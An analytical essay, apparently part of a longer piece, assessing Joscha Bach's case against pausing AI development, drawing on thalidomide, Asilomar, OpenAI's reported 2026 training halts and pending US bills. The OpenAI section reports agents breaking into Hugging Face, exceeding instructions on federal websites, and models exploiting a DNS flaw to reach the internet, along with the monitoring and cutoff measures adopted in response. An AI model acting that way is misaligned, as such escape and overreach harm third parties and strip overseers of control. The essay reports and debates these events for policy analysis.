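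In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. Merrell dropped its application the following March. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had handed out samples to doctors during its trials.

Thalidomide is an example of something that got better because an official delayed it, through the kind of licensing that Bach feared. The FDA eventually approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

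But Kelsey's delay worked partly because other countries did not delay. Americans learned what thalidomide does from children born in Germany, Britain and elsewhere. If every country had waited, someone would have had to discover the danger by testing, and few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals. A worldwide pause in AI would leave no country to learn from. A country that paused alone could learn from the others, but unlike a drug sold only abroad, an AI system that breaks into computers could harm it from anywhere.

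The FDA also illustrates Bach's point about unseen harm. Its caution later kept some beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, from American patients for years after British doctors began prescribing them. The heart patients who might have lived longer were much harder to identify than the children thalidomide had injured.

### The pause in recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They were particularly worried about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about experiments that would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might spread. Nobody had yet fallen ill. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

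About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that scientists should not do the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which scientists still had to breed. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

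This pause is a closer parallel to the one proposed in the letter than thalidomide is. Researchers stopped work before any accident, used the time to write shared rules, and then resumed. It is also awkward for Bach's position, because he told Trazzi that AI needs safety protocols like those in biotechnology, and some of the best-known of those protocols came out of a pause.

Bach could fairly answer that the Asilomar pause may have prevented nothing, since the danger turned out to be small. Asilomar shows that a short delay can produce sensible rules and do little harm, but it is unclear whether those rules saved anyone. Pausing was also easier for the biologists. There were few of them, most depended on public money, and no company stood to lose billions by waiting. They could list the experiments that worried them, whereas nobody in 2023 could say which capabilities the successor to GPT-4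 would have. They had also scheduled a meeting to decide how to resume their work.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

For a test with AI itself, the best evidence comes from OpenAI. On 18 August 2026 it announced a slowdown that included a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. (An Associated Press report dates this first halt to July.)

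OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an accident of the sort Bach wanted people to learn from. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules class as critical, so OpenAI slowed down partly because of a prediction.

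The second pause went further, with OpenAI halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that news of the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

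Training resumed with no live internet access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors its models more widely, including whenever staff use them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

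Some of this resembles what the pause letter asked for. During the September halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In November it brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to check its models and safeguards (*OpenAI's Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These are one company's own arrangements, whereas the letter wanted outside experts to audit rules shared by all the labs.

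Bach asked for evidence that delay had ever made anything better, and OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September looks like a fair example. Engineers could have built the same safeguards while training continued, but the models would have kept running in an environment that leaked. Still, the halt fits Bach's account of how technology improves, in which people see something go wrong and fix it. The August slowdown did not prevent the need for another a month later, which suggests that a pause works best when people know what they are trying to repair.

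The repair was obvious, which counts against Bach. For decades, people had discussed keeping a dangerous AI offline, but OpenAI seems to have needed an accident before it would accept the drawbacks. If that is typical, waiting for harm mainly makes developers willing to act, and an earlier rule might have led to the same repair without the break-ins.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none is law. Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

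Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence that Bach feared, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, although Bach had warned of approval before training. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That spares small developers from having to follow detailed rules, but a regulator that can block a model without fixed standards has to use its judgement, which large companies are usually better at influencing.

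The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. This is close to what Bach accepts, since a company pays for damage that has already happened. But the draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which he opposed.

Bach's complaint that legislators were acting on predictions is much weaker now that they can point to real break-ins. His worry about incumbents still holds, because OpenAI wants a requirement for safety documents that it is already learning to write, while a new competitor would have to start from nothing. The bills also face a president who, Condon reported, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

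Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, it will fall roughly fifteenfold in that time. A compute threshold that Congress set today would then miss many of the models it was meant to cover by the time it took effect. Lowering the threshold to include them would bring the rules closer to covering Bach's small group of kids.

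## What would be lost by waiting

Even a pause that made AI safer would be a mistake if people lost more by waiting than they gained, and Bach thought they could lose a great deal. He expected technological civilization to crash, possibly before anyone had built AGI, and he thought a planet without AGI would miss the next stage in the history of life.

### The expected crash

Bach said on The Inside View that "per default, we are dead". He meant the end of a peaceful technological society with plenty of food more than extinction. The human population was a few hundred million for most of the agricultural age and is now in the billions, and only three or four generations have lived in anything like modern comfort. He thought that growth this fast tends to end in a crash.

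On the Lex Fridman Podcast he attributed this comfort to a "giant deposit of fossil fuels" and doubted that it would end smoothly. He compared his view to that of a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, *The Limits to Growth*. *The Limits to Growth* simulated population, industry, farming, pollution and natural resources, and when growth continued as before, the simulated world collapsed during the twenty-first century. Bach worried that people may feel the harm from what they do only generations later, and that it can keep growing after they stop. Fridman asked whether humanity might always stop just short of the cliff. Bach thought that was possible, but less likely than going over.

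The evidence for this is mixed. In some of the 1972 report's scenarios, the world avoided collapse. Bach suspected that the climate had reached its tipping points in the late 1980s. But most climate models show warming roughly levelling off once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, although the seas keep rising for centuries.

Trazzi asked whether Bach meant something like a 90% chance that most people would die within fifty years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach said, adding that science fiction writers who look fifty years ahead are usually terribly wrong. That is a fair reason not to give a number, but it is also a reason to doubt that the crash will happen. Trazzi accepted that climate change was a serious problem, but he thought it was far from enough to show that everyone dies by default. He considered AI the main danger.

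Bach also thought AI was the most likely way to save humanity, and told Fridman that if humanity continues, "it'll be due to AI". He thought leaders had stopped planning far ahead because the world now changes faster than anyone can predict. With good enough AI, he thought, people could find out how a purchase or a business decision would affect the rest of the planet before making it.

This is why he feared an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest like those of the 1970s and the late 1980s. If people turned the current boom into another winter, he told Trazzi, "this might have been our last chance to build AI as a species". He doubted that people could sustain advanced technology for many more decades. He also thought that having so many people free to spend their days working out how to build a mind was a rare luxury.

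### Fungi, bacteria and the value of humanity

Bach told Fridman, "I don't think that life on earth is about humans." He valued the way living things hold off entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down, by building structures that can act and become aware. He saw humanity as a small part of that and, like most species, a temporary one. He thought Yudkowsky had committed himself to "a very narrow human aesthetic". Bach said that from the wider point of view, preventing AI "looks like a very big sin".

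When Fridman asked how many of the possible futures with AI he would be happy with, Bach said it depended on which perspective he was taking, and that he lived mostly by human perspectives rather than the wider view.

Bach's favourite illustration was photosynthesis. He told Fridman to imagine the fungi getting together as plants began to displace them, and agreeing to slow photosynthesis down and regulate it. "This doesn't look good to me," he said. (The biology is loose, since bacteria were filling the air with oxygen long before there were any plants.)

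When Trazzi asked whether Bach would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs could exist, Bach replied with an analogy rather than a yes or no. He asked Trazzi to imagine being an early bacterium that could foresee the effects of photosynthesis and was wondering whether to delay it "for a few billion years". In his analogy, the new organisms would displace many of the old ones, though some would survive around undersea vents. But without photosynthesis, there would have been no animals or people.

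Bach's comparison with photosynthesis is meant to show that those who stand to lose their place are poor judges of a change, because they cannot value what comes after them. This is a reasonable warning about bias, but everyone who hears the story knows that photosynthesis turned out well and is descended from the organisms that benefited. The old bacteria also survive in Bach's story. Supporters of a pause doubt that AI will turn out well and that humans will survive it. The delay in the story also lasts billions of years, whereas a six-month delay to photosynthesis would have made no difference.

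### Trazzi's and Leahy's replies

Trazzi liked the comparison but thought it left out the odds. He guessed that AI built at that time had perhaps a 1% or 10% chance of turning out well by default. He said bacteria facing a 90% chance of all dying would not press the button. Bach replied at length about forests in *The Lord of the Rings* and never disputed the number, although elsewhere in the interview he said AGI was unlikely to wipe people out.

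Trazzi then argued from Bach's own values that, if the future could hold enormous numbers of new minds, going too fast might leave only a small chance of reaching it, and going more slowly could protect it. "I think we want the same thing," he said. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2003. He calculated that, for someone who wants the most good over the whole future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But that calculation works only if people can still build the technology after the delay, and Bach doubted they could. Bach answered Trazzi by attacking people who want to lock in the status quo, although Trazzi did not want to do that.

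Leahy's objection was about people alive now. Trazzi read Bach a passage from the debate between Bach and Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk. In it, Leahy said that good AI doesn't happen by magic and that if nobody does the work, "you die, Joscha, you die". Bach replied that he expected to die within about thirty years anyway, but agreed that somebody had to do the work.

Bach also thought Leahy was treating a preference, that he and his mother should not die, as if it settled the matter. Trazzi said Leahy was using that preference to test moral theories: if one recommends sacrificing his mother, he looks for another. Bach answered that people can change what they want, as parents do when they take a child to the dentist, and that he would eventually have to make way for his own children.

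This is a weak answer to Leahy. People who die of old age can leave children behind, but if everyone dies at once, no children survive. Bach himself said the point of being a parent is to carry the family into the next generation, so by his own standard extinction is much worse than many ordinary deaths. He could reply that AIs would be descendants too. He had written that he did not want to die but wanted "our mind children to live even more". When Trazzi asked whether he cared more about them than about his actual children, Bach said he cared about all his children.

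Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a crash is and how likely AI is to go well. But Bach also said that, even in the best case, people would gradually evolve into something they would no longer care about. He and Leahy could agree on every probability, and Bach could still call that future a success while Leahy called it a loss.

People alive now could also lose by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI quickly ended disease and ageing, a six-month delay might lead to some 30 million more deaths. Bach did not rely on this argument. He said his parents were content to die once they had done their part, and that he felt the same.

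### How long a delay could be worth it

Since Bach declined to give probabilities, the numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that AGI has a 90% chance of turning out well if people build it now, and a 95% chance if they wait. Suppose also that civilization has a 1% chance each year of losing the ability to build it. After a delay of t years, the chance of a good outcome is

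0.95 × 0.99^t

A six-month delay gives about 94.5%, which is better than 90%, but a thirty-year delay gives only about 70%. The break-even point is a delay of about 5.4 years.

The break-even point comes sooner under a more pessimistic view of civilization. If people have an even chance of losing the technology within thirty years, as Bach's remark about decades roughly suggests, the yearly risk is about 2.3% and the break-even point is about 2.3 years. A six-month pause would do more harm than good only if the yearly risk were above 10%. At that rate, people would have only about a one-in-three chance of still being able to build AGI after ten years.

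Trazzi's pessimism about AI, by contrast, favors waiting. If waiting raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%, a delay of up to 69 years would be worth a 1% yearly risk.

The expected crash is therefore a much better argument against Yudkowsky's open-ended stop than against the pause letter. Bach could reply that waiting improves nothing, so any delay is a loss. But if the risk of a crash is 1% a year, a six-month pause would only have to raise the chance of a good outcome from 90% to about 90.5% to offset that risk.

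He could also say that short pauses tend to become permanent. This is the better reply because even a weak tendency would be enough. In the original example, a six-month pause becomes a bad bet if it has more than about a 5% chance of never ending. The letter's open-ended condition for building powerful systems makes that risk more plausible. But biologists resumed their experiments after the 1974 pause, and OpenAI resumed training after its halts in 2026.

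### How AGI can be both inevitable and at risk

In the same answer to Trazzi, Bach said that an AI winter might end the last chance to build AI and that it was "almost inevitable" that somebody would plug the existing components together. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because a halt cannot prevent AGI if it is coming whatever people do.

AI could be both inevitable and possible to lose if "inevitable" means inevitable for as long as there is a technological society with money and talent going into AI. Bach thought no treaty could stop everyone while those conditions lasted, but a crash or a loss of interest could end them. The earlier AI winters happened without any agreement between states, because results disappointed and funders gave up.

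This reading makes Bach consistent, but it means his two arguments apply to different pauses. A pause that nobody can enforce will not bring on an AI winter, so it doesn't threaten the last chance. To cause a winter, a pause would have to work well enough to drive away money and researchers for years. An enforced worldwide stop might do that, but six months in which companies kept selling and improving GPT-4 probably would not have. Researchers also came back after both earlier winters, so a third would end the last chance only if civilization crashed before the winter was over.

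### Conscious AI instead of a pause

Bach wanted people to work on conscious AI that would choose to cooperate with them, an idea he had described on The Jim Rutt Show before GPT-4 came out. He argued that an AI that dealt with people only through force or trade would have no reason to leave them their fields once it wanted the land for solar panels. People also bind themselves to one another by love, which he described, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, as the discovery that someone else serves the same higher purpose. He thought this might be specified precisely enough to build into a machine.

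Later that year, he told Trazzi that there should be an "AI consciousness initiative". He feared that an AI born into a war with people and other AIs might wipe out life on Earth before it could work out whether to cooperate. He called research into AI that can share purposes with people the most important AI safety research, and said that nobody was doing it. He described existing language models to Fridman as golems, machines that carry out a task without being conscious, and said that building conscious AI should be "the primary goal".

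Bach reasoned that an AI would respect people as conscious beings only if it thought consciousness was worth having. Even then it might not, since people value their own consciousness yet keep billions of animals in factory farms. On The Jim Rutt Show, Bach suggested that fast machine minds might see people much as people see plants. When his host hoped they would be kind gardeners, Bach asked whether they wouldn't prune people.

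In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious AI, because he fears such AI could suffer on a vast scale. Bach told Fridman that an advanced AI would not suffer for long, because suffering comes from one part of a mind failing to regulate another, and the AI could repair itself. He admitted that a short time by human standards might feel much longer to a fast machine.

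The institute he had wished for now exists. Foresight Institute's *Joscha Bach* lists a 2024 talk in which he presented the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Hikari Sorensen*, a researcher who joined at its launch has worked there since April 2025. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* describes it as a non-profit with Bach on its board and in charge of its direction. Its research topics include neural cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each update based on the states of their neighbours.

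CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* sets out the institute's Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, which holds that consciousness is a pattern of functions that makes a mind more coherent, and that engineers could build and test this pattern. The institute was still recruiting engineers and looking for funders when it published this summary. It promoted a three-day symposium in California in April 2026 (CIMC's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium*), and its one-day conference in Berlin, scheduled for 11 September, sold out (CIMC's *Computational Consciousness*).

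Bach has helped to create a field of research, but there is no sign yet that the institute has built a conscious machine, let alone one that has chosen to cooperate with people. In its summary of the white paper, CIMC discusses how to build and recognise consciousness and the ethics of doing so, but does not mention cooperation, which was supposed to keep people safe.

Some of the most striking work has come from elsewhere, and on the kind of model that Bach thought was probably the wrong place to start. Researchers found something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called "a landmark in consciousness research". In their theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The structure in the model appeared during training, without anyone having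 designed it.

Other scientists doubt that Bach's project can succeed. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and that trying to create conscious AI is a bad idea anyway. (In early 2023, Bach had said that he agreed with Seth on everything so far.) Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi later argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects that the three define intelligence so broadly that any ability a psychologist could measure in an AI counts as intelligence, and so cannot count as evidence of consciousness.

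If Seth is right, Bach loses both his alternative to a pause and much of his reason for thinking that waiting would be a loss. He valued AGI largely because it would bring more consciousness into the world, so never building an unconscious AGI would be a much smaller loss. The world would still miss any help such a machine could give in avoiding a crash.

Even if Seth is wrong, building AGI quickly may not produce the minds that Bach hopes for. In a later conversation with Rutt, Bach treated intelligence and consciousness as largely separate, and gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example of something highly intelligent but not conscious. If so, the big labs could build AGI that isn't conscious while his institute was still working on its grids of cells. A pause in the largest training runs would have given experiments like those more time without restricting them.
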